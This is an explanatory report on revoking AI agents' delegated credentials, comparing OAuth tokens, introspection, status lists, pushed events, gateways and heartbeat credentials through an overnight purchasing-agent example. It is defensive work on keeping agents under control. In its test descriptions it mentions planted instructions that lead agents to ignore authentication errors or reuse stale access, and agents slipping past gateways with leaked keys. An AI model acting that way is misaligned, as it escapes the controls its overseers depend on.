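# Revoking the Delegated Credentials of AI Agents, and Who Is Accountable When No Human Is Present

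## Agents, credentials and delegation

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions in other systems, such as placing orders, moving files or changing the settings of a server. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose business it does. To get into those other systems the agent presents credentials: data, such as a token, a key or a certificate, that prove who it is or what it may do. Behind the credentials stands a delegation, the principal's grant of authority to act for it within limits. Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or a delegation before it would have expired. (In law the word "agent" has an older meaning, someone with power to bind another person in dealings with outsiders, and software that is an agent in the technical sense need not be one in the legal sense.)

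Many agents now run unattended, so some person or mechanism must be able to stop them, and somebody must answer for what they did in the meantime. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Heather Flanagan (2026), who writes on digital identity, gives liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. She was writing after a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets the internet's technical standards. If her travel-booking agent overspends, or buys the one thing she told it not to buy, working out who should bear the loss requires knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did.

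### Identity, credential and authority

Identity is who is calling, a credential is the proof, and authority is what the caller may do. In everyday life the three usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. At a warehouse door, for example, a guard might recognize a woman from accounts who has left her badge at home and isn't allowed in the stockroom. She has only an identity. A stranger who finds a working badge in the car park can unlock the door, but he has only a credential, because the guard doesn't know him and no one has given him permission to enter. A driver whom the warehouse manager has told by phone to collect a pallet has authority, but the guard has never seen her and she doesn't have her badge yet.

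Identity and authority are also separate in software requests. Flanagan points out that knowing which program is making a request reveals very little about whether a service should allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has authority without learning which person granted it. She adds that identity standards have often blurred the line between a piece of software and one running instance of it. If a hundred running copies of a purchasing program share one identity, a firm may have to stop all of them to stop the one that has gone wrong.

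### How OAuth hands out access

OAuth is the usual way to delegate access online. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines its current version. Before OAuth, a person who wanted an outside application to access her data gave it her password. The application stored the password and could do everything she could. She could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also revoked every other application's access. OAuth gives each application its own credential.

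Four parties take part. The user controls some data or service. The client is the application that wants access, and for present purposes an agent is a client. The authorization server checks the user's approval and issues tokens. The relying service (OAuth's own term is "resource server") holds whatever the client wants to use. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The client asks for the user's authorization, normally by sending her to the authorization server.
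2. She logs in there and approves, and the client receives a grant, a credential that represents her approval.
3. The client proves its own identity to the authorization server and hands over the grant.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The client presents the access token to the relying service.
6. The relying service validates the token and, if it is good, serves the request.

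The client never receives the user's password. The access token is a string that represents a stated scope (what the client may do) and lifetime. It can be a reference used to look up the authorization details, or it can contain those details under a digital signature. This difference affects how quickly a revocation takes effect.

Access tokens are usually short-lived, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the relying service, and receives a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. A client such as an AI agent can therefore keep working long after the user has left, even if each access token lasts only an hour. OAuth also lets a client get an access token with no user involved, by presenting only its own credentials. The client then acts either for itself or under an arrangement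 that someone made earlier with the authorization server.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that anyone holding them can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave tokens and API keys (fixed passwords for programs) unprotected in configuration files and logs, where any person or program that finds them can call the service. Newer extensions tie a token to a key that only the proper client holds, which prevents many stolen tokens from being used. These extensions don't stop an agent that has misread its instructions, because it is the proper client and holds both the token and the key.

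OAuth matters for agents partly because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, relies on it. MCP follows the next version, OAuth 2.1. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), which specifies that version, was still a draft when it was updated in September.

### A purchasing agent at two in the morning

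An invented firm runs a purchasing agent overnight. The purchasing manager has given the agent a mandate, a recorded statement of what it may do, under which conditions and until when. This mandate lets it reorder listed parts from approved suppliers within a spending limit. A sub-agent, a smaller agent that takes on part of the work, checks stock levels for the purchasing agent and also for the maintenance department's agent, which has its own delegation. The firm is the deployer because it put the purchasing agent to work and set its permissions. It built none of the software. It rents the agent from a vendor, which runs it on another company's model.

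| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:40 | The authorization server issues the purchasing agent an access token, good for one hour |
| 01:55 | The agent queues an order with a supplier |
| 02:00 | An automatic spending alarm revokes the agent's credential |
| 02:10 | The supplier accepts the order |
| 02:40 | The token would have expired on its own |

The manager sleeps through all of it. Nobody approved the order at 01:55, and software that someone configured months before raised the alarm at 02:00. The order is still unfinished when the authority it began under is revoked. Ten minutes later the firm may owe money for parts that its own safeguard was meant to stop it buying. The stock-checker may still be counting shelves for a purchasing agent that can no longer buy anything, but switching it off would leave the maintenance department without it.

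### Impersonation and delegation

How much the supplier can tell about the 01:55 order depends on whose name the agent uses. The agent might impersonate the purchasing manager. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, an impersonator receives some or all of the other party's rights and becomes indistinguishable from that party wherever those rights apply. The supplier would see an order from the manager, with no sign that an agent had placed it while she was in bed.

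Under delegation the agent keeps an identity of its own, and the token contains both. A shortened version, in the common JSON Web Token format, might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "exp": 1796092800,
  "sub": "purchasing.manager@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds (02:40 on the night in question). The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority is being used, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent using it. Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token. When a client requests an exchange, it sends a token for the subject and, optionally, a second for the actor. If it sends only the subject token, only impersonation is possible. Even if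 it sends both, the authorization server may choose whether to issue a token that contains the two identities.

Actor fields can nest. When the purchasing agent passes a task to the stock-checker, the new token can list the stock-checker as its current actor, with the purchasing agent one level down and the manager still as subject. The token then records the delegation chain, the series of grants from a person through one or more agents to the agent that acts. The standard by Jones and colleagues requires a relying service to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. A stock database that follows the standard therefore cannot reject the stock-checker merely because the purchasing agent, an earlier actor in the same token, has lost its authority.

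*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent the acting party across the kinds of token now in use, or to classify what kind of entity that party is.

Impersonation is common because it is easy. NIST describes people giving agents their own personal and workplace logins, and developers running agents on their own machines under their own accounts. Some agents also click through web pages as a person would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, says that it is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's, and that these agents bypass the controls on programmatic access altogether. The paper argues for replacing impersonation with delegation throughout, chiefly because a log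 that cannot separate the user from the agent is of little use in a later investigation. Delegation can reduce privacy, however. Flanagan warns that a service that can link an agent's tasks to one another and to a person may learn what that person was trying to achieve and under what constraints, as well as what they bought. She stresses that software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user.

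### When no human is present

No human is present at an action when no person sees or approves that particular action before it takes effect. Absence comes in degrees, and a rough scale has four steps:

1. A person approves each action.
2. A person watches and can interrupt.
3. A person only set the agent up.
4. No responsible person can be found.

Requiring a person to approve each action may be the safest arrangement at low volume, but it scales badly. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to maximise clicks, which could lead to hundreds of separate calls within seconds. Nobody can consider hundreds of prompts in that time, and people who face too many begin to approve them by reflex. NIST compares this with a known attack in which criminals flood a victim's phone with login requests until the victim taps "allow". A recorded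 approval is therefore weaker evidence of a human decision than it appears. One partial remedy is to ask the user only about high-risk actions and send the request to her own device, so that the agent can carry on with other work until she answers. This works only if somebody has correctly sorted the risky actions from the routine ones beforehand.

Watching is harder to classify, because whether it counts as human presence depends on the agent's speed as much as on the person's diligence. A supervisor who follows an agent through a slow task and sees each step coming is present. If the same supervisor watches the advertising agent, most of its calls will have taken effect before she has read the first, so she is a witness and does not count as present.

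The purchasing agent is on the third step. A person used their judgement beforehand to set the mandate and the permissions, and software then enforced the limits. South expects much of the oversight of agents to work this way, with people setting budgets, data-access tiers and rates of activity in advance.

The fourth step concerns whether anyone can trace a person afterwards, while the other three concern how closely a person was attending at the time. It can happen through a convenience that MCP used, dynamic client registration, which lets any program sign itself up with a server and obtain credentials on the spot. South objects that when the registration point is open to the public, it fills up with clients that have no link to a real developer, organisation or accountable party. Even if the owner of such a client is watching everything it does, the service it connects to has nobody to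 contact. One proposed fix is for each client to publish a description of itself at a web address, where servers can fetch and check it.

### What existing standards cover

South finds that today's standards work well for an agent that uses several tools inside a single organisation while its user is present. An example is an office assistant that queries the customer database, updates a project tracker and searches internal documents. One identity system covers all three tools, and one set of administrators decides what the assistant may access.

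The paper finds gaps when an agent crosses into another organisation, works long after its user has left, passes tasks to further agents, or serves several people with different permissions at once. When agents pass on tasks, it is hard to narrow the permissions at each step and still let the last service in the chain verify the whole path back to the user. The paper finds no popular protocol for agents that groups share, and it calls revocation along a chain largely unsolved. It also warns that vendors will each build a proprietary identity system, leaving agents needing dozens of identities. These findings are practitioners' judgements about specifications, and the paper does not count how often deployed agents fail. The overnight purchasing agent faces nearly all of these gaps, because it deals with an outside supplier while its manager sleeps and relies on a sub-agent that two departments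 share.

Most of these gaps remained five months later. In a March reply to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity and access layer that agents rely on as still maturing in its use and deployment.

NIST had published its own proposal in February. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents inside businesses, and to publish a practical guide with worked examples. Systems would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to its user, and tie each action to the software that performed it. The proposal covers agents ranging from those that need human approval to those that act autonomously in response to an input, roughly the first three steps of the scale. NIST asked the public, among other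 things, how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how to bind an agent's action to a human authorization. The proposal excludes outside agents from untrusted sources for now, so it would give little help to a supplier that receives orders from strangers' agents.

In the August post, which drew on public comments, NIST argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it, and that businesses can do much of this with existing standards. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop has little or no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session in November, reported that the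 February proposal had drawn more than 600 formal responses and still described the demonstration project as planned. A firm that deploys a purchasing agent at the end of 2026 can get most of the parts ready-made, but it has to work out for itself how they fit together.

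## Methods of revoking a credential and the delay each leaves

When the spending alarm revoked the purchasing agent's credential at 02:00, the agent's access token had forty minutes left before it expired. The supplier's ordering service might have kept accepting the token for all of that time or none of it, depending on how the service checks tokens. Every method of revocation leaves an exposure window, which is the time between the decision to revoke and the last moment the credential still works. Shortening this window usually has drawbacks during normal operation, and some methods shorten it only while the network is up.

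### Why a signed token is hard to recall

The authorization server can revoke a reference token by deleting the record the token points to, as Parecki notes in *Global Token Revocation* (2026). With a self-contained, signed token, the relying service checks the signature with a public key downloaded earlier, reads the expiry time and serves the request without contacting the authorization server, which may not have kept a copy of the token.

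Local checking is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, a proposal for agent identity, measured 0.049 milliseconds to verify a signed token. But a local check cannot detect anything that happened after the server issued the token, including its revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a proposal from Accenture Labs, conclude that revoking a token that services check purely offline is extremely hard or even impossible. Any intermediary that makes revocation easier adds delay to the transaction.

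### From minutes to calls

Suppose the purchasing agent makes one call every two seconds. If the alarm revokes its token at 02:00 but the supplier accepts the token until 02:40, the agent can make another 1,200 calls. A five-minute token would allow at most 150 calls after revocation, and a heartbeat scheme with a 40-second window would allow at most 20.

| Credential | Longest window | Calls at one every two seconds | Calls at 100 a second |
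|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token with 40 minutes left | 2,400 s | 1,200 | 240,000 |
| Five-minute token | 300 s | 150 | 30,000 |
| Credential with a 40-second heartbeat window | 40 s | 20 | 4,000 |

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) focuses on the last column. The number of requests an agent can make after revocation is at most its request rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. A 60-second lifetime hardly matters for a person who makes one request a second, but an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000 in that time.

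Parakhin proposes a credential that expires after a fixed number of calls, *n*. The agent must then request another, which the issuer refuses if the delegation has been revoked. An agent that has used *k* calls at revocation has *n* − *k* left, however fast it works. Parakhin simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step. After revocation, it made 6,000 calls with credentials that lasted 60 steps, 500 when the issuer sent out the revocation over a network with a five-step delay, and 50 with 50-call credentials. These results follow directly from the simulation's settings, and a 500-call credential would have done no better than sending out the revocation.

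With a call limit alone, an idle agent with ten calls left could still make them next week, so a deployer would want a time limit too. If the calls place orders, even ten can be expensive.

### Short expiry

The simplest method is for the authorization server to issue access tokens that last a few minutes, which requires no revocation message to the supplier. The agent keeps exchanging its refresh token for new access tokens. Once the firm revokes the delegation, the server refuses the next exchange, and the agent loses access when its current token expires. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a lifetime of about five minutes. The purchasing agent could then make at most 150 calls after the alarm, and about 75 on average if the alarm is equally likely to go off at any point in a token's life.

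A broken connection between the supplier and the firm does not lengthen this window, because the supplier needs only its own clock to tell when the credential has expired. A broken connection between the agent and the authorization server is more disruptive, because the agent cannot renew its credential and stops within five minutes even though nobody has revoked it.

The main drawback of short-lived tokens is the extra load on the authorization server. For 1,000 agents, one-hour tokens require 1,000 renewals an hour and five-minute tokens require 12,000. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives this burden on the issuer as the drawback of relying on such tokens.

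### Asking the issuer at each use

Introspection lets the relying service check whether a token is still valid. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the service sends the token to the authorization server. The server must run every check that applies: whether the token has expired or been revoked, whether its signature is valid, and whether this service may accept it. The reply contains an `active` field. If its value is false, the reply should contain nothing else, to avoid disclosing the server's internal state.

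If the supplier checks the token's status at every call, the 02:00 revocation stops the next one. Because these checks create traffic, Richer's standard lets a service store a result and reuse it, but a revoked token still works while the service relies on that result. Designers choose how long a service stores results, but it may not keep one past the token's stated expiry. Storing results for one minute would allow the purchasing agent 30 more calls. Highly sensitive services can turn storage off and accept the extra traffic.

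The delay per call depends on the distance to the issuer. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, simulated a link between data-centre regions with a 50-millisecond round trip, about a thousand times as long as Prakash's local signature check. That is still short compared with the rest of an agent's work. The language model in Deochake's tests took 1.3 to 8.9 seconds per call, so a 50-millisecond check would have added at most 4%. Load on the issuer is the better argument against checking every call.

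When the relying service cannot reach the issuer, it can fail closed, refusing all calls, including those from honest agents. Or it can fail open, accepting any token with a valid signature, even a revoked one, until the connection returns. Deochake describes introspection as failing open, but the service's operator chooses between the two, and a reference token has no signature to check.

Introspection also shows the issuer when and where an agent uses each token. A firm that runs its own authorization server may find this useful, but if a shopper's agent gets its tokens from a large identity provider, that provider gets a record of the shopper's activity.

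### Revocation endpoints

A revocation endpoint is an address at the authorization server that accepts requests to withdraw tokens. The 2013 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* provides one for client applications to revoke tokens they no longer need. Subramanian and Sengupta note that the revocation must then reach the services that would otherwise accept the token. The design suits a user logging out better than a runaway agent, because the agent is the client, and a firm should not have to depend on it to revoke its own token.

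Parecki's *Global Token Revocation* would let an outside party request revocation, for example a security tool that has detected odd behaviour or the company login system after an employee is dismissed. The caller proves its identity and names a user. The authorization server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. It *should* also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki makes this optional because it may be impossible with self-contained tokens. A server can therefore report success without having revoked any access tokens. The success code, 204, means only that revocation has begun, and the server may send a separate notice when it has finished.

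For the purchasing agent, such a request would stop renewals at 02:00 but might leave the current token working until 02:40. Because the request must identify a person, the firm would have to name the purchasing manager. That would log her out of everything that depends on the same authorization server, and the agent could not resume on her authority until she woke up and logged in. An attacker could use the endpoint to lock out an entire workforce, so Parecki recommends giving each caller a credential that can only revoke access for that caller's own users.

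If the security tool cannot reach the authorization server, the revocation does not begin. The design is also harder to use because Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF.

### What happened with web certificates

Websites have had the same problem for much longer. A web certificate is an issuer's signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular site. If a thief copies the key, the issuer has to revoke the certificate, and the revocation has to reach browsers.

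Looker and colleagues describe the shortcomings of successive methods for checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Issuers first published lists of revoked certificates, which scaled badly. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser check a single certificate, much as introspection does for tokens, but each check revealed to a third party which site the user was visiting. In a later variant called stapling, the site fetches its own status report and attaches it to the connection. This protects the visitor's privacy better, but the report is less up to date.

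Browsers also commonly skipped the check. When they did make it, most loaded the page even if no answer came, because a slow issuer would otherwise have made working sites unreachable. An attacker who could impersonate a site on a network could often block the status request on that network too, so the check was least reliable during the attacks it was meant to stop.

The industry has since relied more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree common rules, voted to reduce the maximum life of a public web certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Even 47 days is very long by the standards of agent credentials. Some researchers have proposed cryptographic methods that would let a browser check a certificate without revealing which one, but Looker and colleagues report that in 2026 these methods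 still have scaling problems and lack a standard.

A supplier that gets no answer to an introspection request must choose whether to accept or refuse the credential, the same choice the browser makers faced. Refusing may be easier for the supplier than for them, because an agent can try again in a minute and no customer is looking at an error page.

### Published status lists

A status list revives the old certificate list in a much smaller form. It works as follows:

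1. The issuer gives each token a position in a long row of bits and writes that position into the token.
2. To revoke the token, the issuer changes the bit at that position.
3. The issuer compresses the row, signs it and publishes it.
4. The relying service downloads the list, keeps a copy and looks up the bit for each token it receives.

At one bit each, the statuses of a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression. The service can check thousands of tokens against one download, so the issuer handles far fewer requests than under introspection. The issuer also sees only that someone fetched the list, a privacy advantage that Looker and colleagues call herd privacy.

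The exposure window is the time until the next list comes out plus the time the service keeps its old copy. If the firm publishes every five minutes and the supplier keeps each copy for five, the window can reach ten minutes, or 300 calls by the purchasing agent. That is twice the worst case for a five-minute token. Status lists therefore make most sense for credentials that must last for days or months.

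During a network failure the supplier has only its old copy. It can keep using that copy, in which case a revoked token may work until it expires, or it can refuse calls once the copy is too old. In November 2026 the specification was in final editing before publication as an IETF standard.

### Pushed security events

An issuer can also push revocation events to the relying service, so the service does not have to check a list or make an introspection request. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of three standards for this, including the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The framework governs how one system sends signed security events to another, and CAEP defines particular events, including one for a revoked session. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, receivers can use these events to reduce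 access for robotic as well as human users.

The supplier first sets up a stream with the firm. When the alarm goes off at 02:00, the firm's system sends a "session revoked" event, and the supplier's system acknowledges it and ends the session. The supplier can instead collect events at intervals. An interoperability profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) requires receivers to support at least one of these two delivery methods. The exposure window is the delivery time plus however long the supplier takes to act, since an acknowledgement proves only that the event arrived. If the supplier collects events every ten seconds and acts at once, the purchasing agent can make about five more calls.

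If delivery fails and nobody notices, the only limit on the delay is the token's expiry time. The supplier receives no events, as it would on a night when there are none to send. It can check whether delivery is working by asking the sender for a test event, which the profile requires senders to provide.

This method adds little overhead to each call, but both parties must agree to it beforehand. The purchasing firm can arrange a stream with its ten largest suppliers more easily than with every shop on the internet. The recipient also learns something about the firm's security troubles from each event. A presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, listed Apple, Disney, SailPoint and Thales among the adopters, based on product documentation or participation in an interoperability event. This is evidence that working software exists, but it does not show how many services cut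 off a session when an event arrives.

### A gateway that keeps the real credential

Access is easier to revoke when the agent never holds the credential. The agent instead sends each request to a gateway, a program that checks the current rules, attaches the credential and forwards the request to the outside service. To revoke access, the firm changes a record at the gateway. The service provider doesn't have to do anything, and the agent's next call fails.

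Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar design, a credential wallet that runs as a separate process outside the text that the language model can read. The wallet communicates directly with the outside service and returns to the agent only whether the check passed. Its main purpose is to stop attackers from using planted instructions to trick the agent into revealing its credentials. They say that it reduces this risk without eliminating it. The wallet also leaves fewer copies of the credentials to recall.

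*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for a server-side control layer, requires revocation to take effect immediately, both when an agent asks which tools are available and when it calls one. A single gateway can plausibly do this for new calls. A firm with gateways in several regions has to send the change to all of them and check that each one applies it, since a gateway can receive a revocation without enforcing it, a distinction reflected in the title of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

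If the gateway fails, the agent can do nothing, so the system fails closed without special configuration. However, every request must make an extra stop, and the failure of a single machine halts all the firm's agents. The gateway is also an attractive target for thieves because it sees all the agents' traffic and holds all their credentials. It controls only the calls that pass through it, so an agent can bypass it by finding an API key that a developer has left in a configuration file, which NIST warns is common.

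### Withdrawing access as a task proceeds

A gateway makes revocation practical even when nothing has gone wrong. An agent often needs a file or service for only one part of a job but keeps access until the job ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system built to withdraw such access as soon as the agent no longer needs it.

In one example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the request against a contract that the deployer wrote beforehand and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of use and that stage of the work. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it can no longer read or change the file. Only trusted events, such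 as a test that PORTICO launched or a person's decision, can end a stage, so the agent cannot end one by announcing that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent tried to read the file again afterwards, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was instructed to reuse its old access to write files, alter version-control data or contact outside servers. The version without revocation carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

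These results are nearly guaranteed by the systems' design, since a system that never cancels handles will keep accepting them. They show that the cancellation works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would reuse old access without being told to, and Santos-Grueiro does not present them as an estimate of that.

Agents under PORTICO finished 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while agents that kept their access to the end finished all 42. Sometimes the contract closed access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and sometimes the agent failed to ask again. If PORTICO has already approved a call when access closes, the call can still take effect unless the system checks the handle again immediately before it runs. The tested version avoided this by processing one request at a time, which a busy purchasing system might not be able to do.

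### Heartbeats

Most credentials work until they expire or somebody withdraws them. Under Deochake's protocol, a sub-agent's credential works only while its parent, the agent or control program above it, keeps producing fresh signed messages called heartbeats. The operator revokes the credential by stopping the parent, without having to send a message to the sub-agent or the services it uses.

#### Keys and checks

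Each agent signs its own requests with an identity key pair. It uses the identity key to derive a heartbeat key pair, which signs only heartbeats, and a child derivation key, which generates identity keys for its sub-agents. A sub-agent never receives its parent's private keys. Its credential ties it to one parent by including a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the parent's public heartbeat key combined with the sub-agent's identifier.

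The parent divides time into short periods called epochs. In each epoch it hashes its public heartbeat key together with the epoch's number, signs the result and sends it out. A heartbeat is about 168 bytes. For 1,000 sub-agents at ten-second intervals, the total traffic is about 16 kilobytes a second.

When a sub-agent calls a service, the service first sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with a recent heartbeat and returns the result with its credential. The service accepts the call only if it passes four checks:

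1. The heartbeat is no older than the permitted maximum.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The fingerprint in the credential matches this parent and this sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent's own signature is valid.

For these checks, the service needs a clock and a previously stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key. It does not need to connect to the issuer.

#### The bound

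Deochake proves that the exposure window *W* satisfies

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*max is the maximum permitted age of a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and uses a maximum age of 30. The service measures age in whole epochs, so it accepts a heartbeat during the epoch in which the parent made it and during the next three. If the parent stops just after sending a heartbeat at the start of an epoch, its sub-agents can keep working for 40 seconds. A service whose clock is slow underestimates a heartbeat's age, so one second of error can extend the window to 41.

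If the firm's control server had been the purchasing agent's parent, the alarm could have stopped the heartbeats at 02:00:00. The agent would have lost access by 02:00:40, after at most 20 more calls. But the supplier would have needed to install the extra checks and store the control server's key before that night.

The protocol thus depends on accurate clocks, whereas introspection depends on a network. This is often a good trade-off, because ordinary time synchronisation keeps clock errors below a tenth of a second. A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow would have a window of up to 70 seconds, and with a larger error the guarantee no longer holds. A fast clock makes the service refuse honest agents.

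#### What the tests found

With the recommended settings, Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds, just under the 40-second bound. With two-second heartbeats, the window was 7.8 seconds against a bound of 8. One test exceeded its 8-second bound when the lowest agent in a three-level hierarchy lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this test as a pass, but the paper describes the bound as deterministic, so even a small excess violates it.

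Other tests used agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Five workers were making continuous tool calls when Deochake killed the program directing them. Workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds. Workers with heartbeats made 48 more in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the size of the gap depends on when the OAuth count ended. At that rate, the OAuth workers would have made about 14,000 calls over the full hour.

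Deochake also killed the root of a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents. All 48 descendants lost access within the 20-second bound for that test, the slowest after 16 seconds. In another test, a worker received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The worker tried to comply, but all ten of its calls after the window failed, because the service runs the checks, and instructions to the agent cannot change them.

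The headline result is a 90-fold reduction in the exposure window compared with OAuth, or 3,600 seconds divided by 40. It assumes that a one-hour token is revoked immediately after issue and that the relying service never checks with the issuer. The reduction would be 60-fold for the purchasing agent's token, which had 40 minutes left, and 7.5-fold for a five-minute token. A service that uses introspection at every call and stores no answers does better than heartbeats while its connection lasts. Deochake's comparison gives introspection a window of 15 to 60 minutes, but those are token lifetimes, which introspection is meant to avoid waiting out. Heartbeats have a stronger advantage when a service has lost contact with the issuer, because introspection then returns no answer and status lists go out of date, while the heartbeat window stays at 40 seconds.

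#### False denials and stolen keys

The service cannot distinguish a lost heartbeat from a revocation. In Deochake's simulation of 100 sub-agents, lost heartbeats caused the service to refuse legitimate calls at a rate of 0.01% when 1% of heartbeats were lost, 0.15% at 10% and 1.24% at 30%. These rates are low because a sub-agent loses access only after missing several heartbeats in a row, and the simulation treated each loss as independent, whereas real network failures often come in bursts. If heartbeats stop arriving altogether, for example because the parent crashes, every honest sub-agent stops within 40 seconds.

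One remedy for false denials is to give sub-agents a reserve of heartbeats for future epochs. When 10% of messages were lost, a reserve of three cut false denials from 0.15% to 0.01%. But the reserve also lets a sub-agent keep working for up to 30 seconds longer after its parent stops. Deochake says the operator can still revoke access by changing the parent's heartbeat key, but the change has to reach services over the network. An operator therefore can't have both the 0.01% rate and the 40-second offline bound.

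The protocol also lets a parent revoke one sub-agent without revoking its siblings, by no longer sending it heartbeats. This protection looks weak because all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, and the service's four checks would not detect that an excluded sub-agent had obtained a copy from a sibling. Deochake even suggests distributing heartbeats by passing them from one agent to another.

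A thief who steals a sub-agent's key still needs fresh heartbeats from the parent and loses access after the parent stops, which took 13.2 seconds in Deochake's test. A thief who steals the parent's heartbeat signing key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, even after the real parent stops. The operator then has to tell every service, over the network, to reject the parent's public key. To prevent this theft, Deochake proposes keeping the signing key in secure hardware from which software cannot extract it. If that protection fails while a service is offline, the protocol cannot cut the thief off there until the service reconnects.

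## Which agents lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn

A revocation can take effect within seconds and still stop the wrong agents. When the spending alarm goes off at 02:00, the firm wants the stock-checker to stop counting shelves for the purchasing agent but keep counting them for the maintenance department, which requires revoking the right delegation.

### Four things a firm can revoke

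| What the firm revokes | What that covers | Effect on the stock-checker |
|---|---|---|
| A token | One credential | It may obtain a new token and carry on |
| A grant | The manager's approval, from which the purchasing agent's tokens derive | It gets no new authority through the purchasing agent, but tokens it already holds may keep working |
| One delegation | The authority that the purchasing agent passed to the stock-checker | It stops for purchasing and carries on for maintenance |
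| A whole identity | The stock-checker's registration and everything attached to it | It stops for both departments |

Removing an identity is the right response when attackers have taken over the stock-checker, but it is far too much when the stock-checker is not at fault. South calls this removal de-provisioning and warns that if a firm only revokes an agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and trust relationships, which an attacker could use later. De-provisioning therefore includes deleting the agent from the central identity system, telling other organisations to remove it from their access lists, and transferring or closing down whatever it owned.

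### Delegation as a graph

A delegation graph has a point for each party and an arrow for each delegation, running from the party that gives authority to the party that receives it. The points at the top are roots, whose authority relying services accept without further proof. An agent has authority if a path of arrows leads to it from a root.

The stock-checker has two parents, so the drawing is not a tree. In a tree, each agent has one parent, and withdrawing a delegation would end the authority of every agent below it. The nested actor fields in the stock-checker's token record only one path, so the token doesn't show the stock database that there is a second.

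Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, an August proposal for revoking single delegations, define who should lose authority when a firm withdraws the delegation *e* from the graph *G*:

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* − *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some path connects to a root, and the backslash excludes those still reachable after the withdrawal. An agent therefore loses authority exactly when every path to it from a root uses *e*. A computer can find these agents in only two passes through the graph, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

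Suppose a root delegates to A (the purchasing agent) and B (the maintenance agent), A and B both delegate to C (the stock-checker), and C delegates to D (the barcode reader).

| Withdrawn | Still reachable | Should lose authority | Stopped by cutting the whole subtree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | A, B, C, D | Nobody | C, D |
| C to D | A, B, C | D | D |
| Root to A | B, C, D | A | A, C, D |
| A to C and B to C | A, B | C, D | C, D |

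No agent loses authority when the delegation from A to C is withdrawn, because C and D still receive authority from the root through B. A system that revokes the whole subtree would stop both C and D, although the maintenance department still wants them, an error called over-revocation. Deochake's heartbeat credentials avoid this error only if the stock-checker holds a separate credential for each parent.

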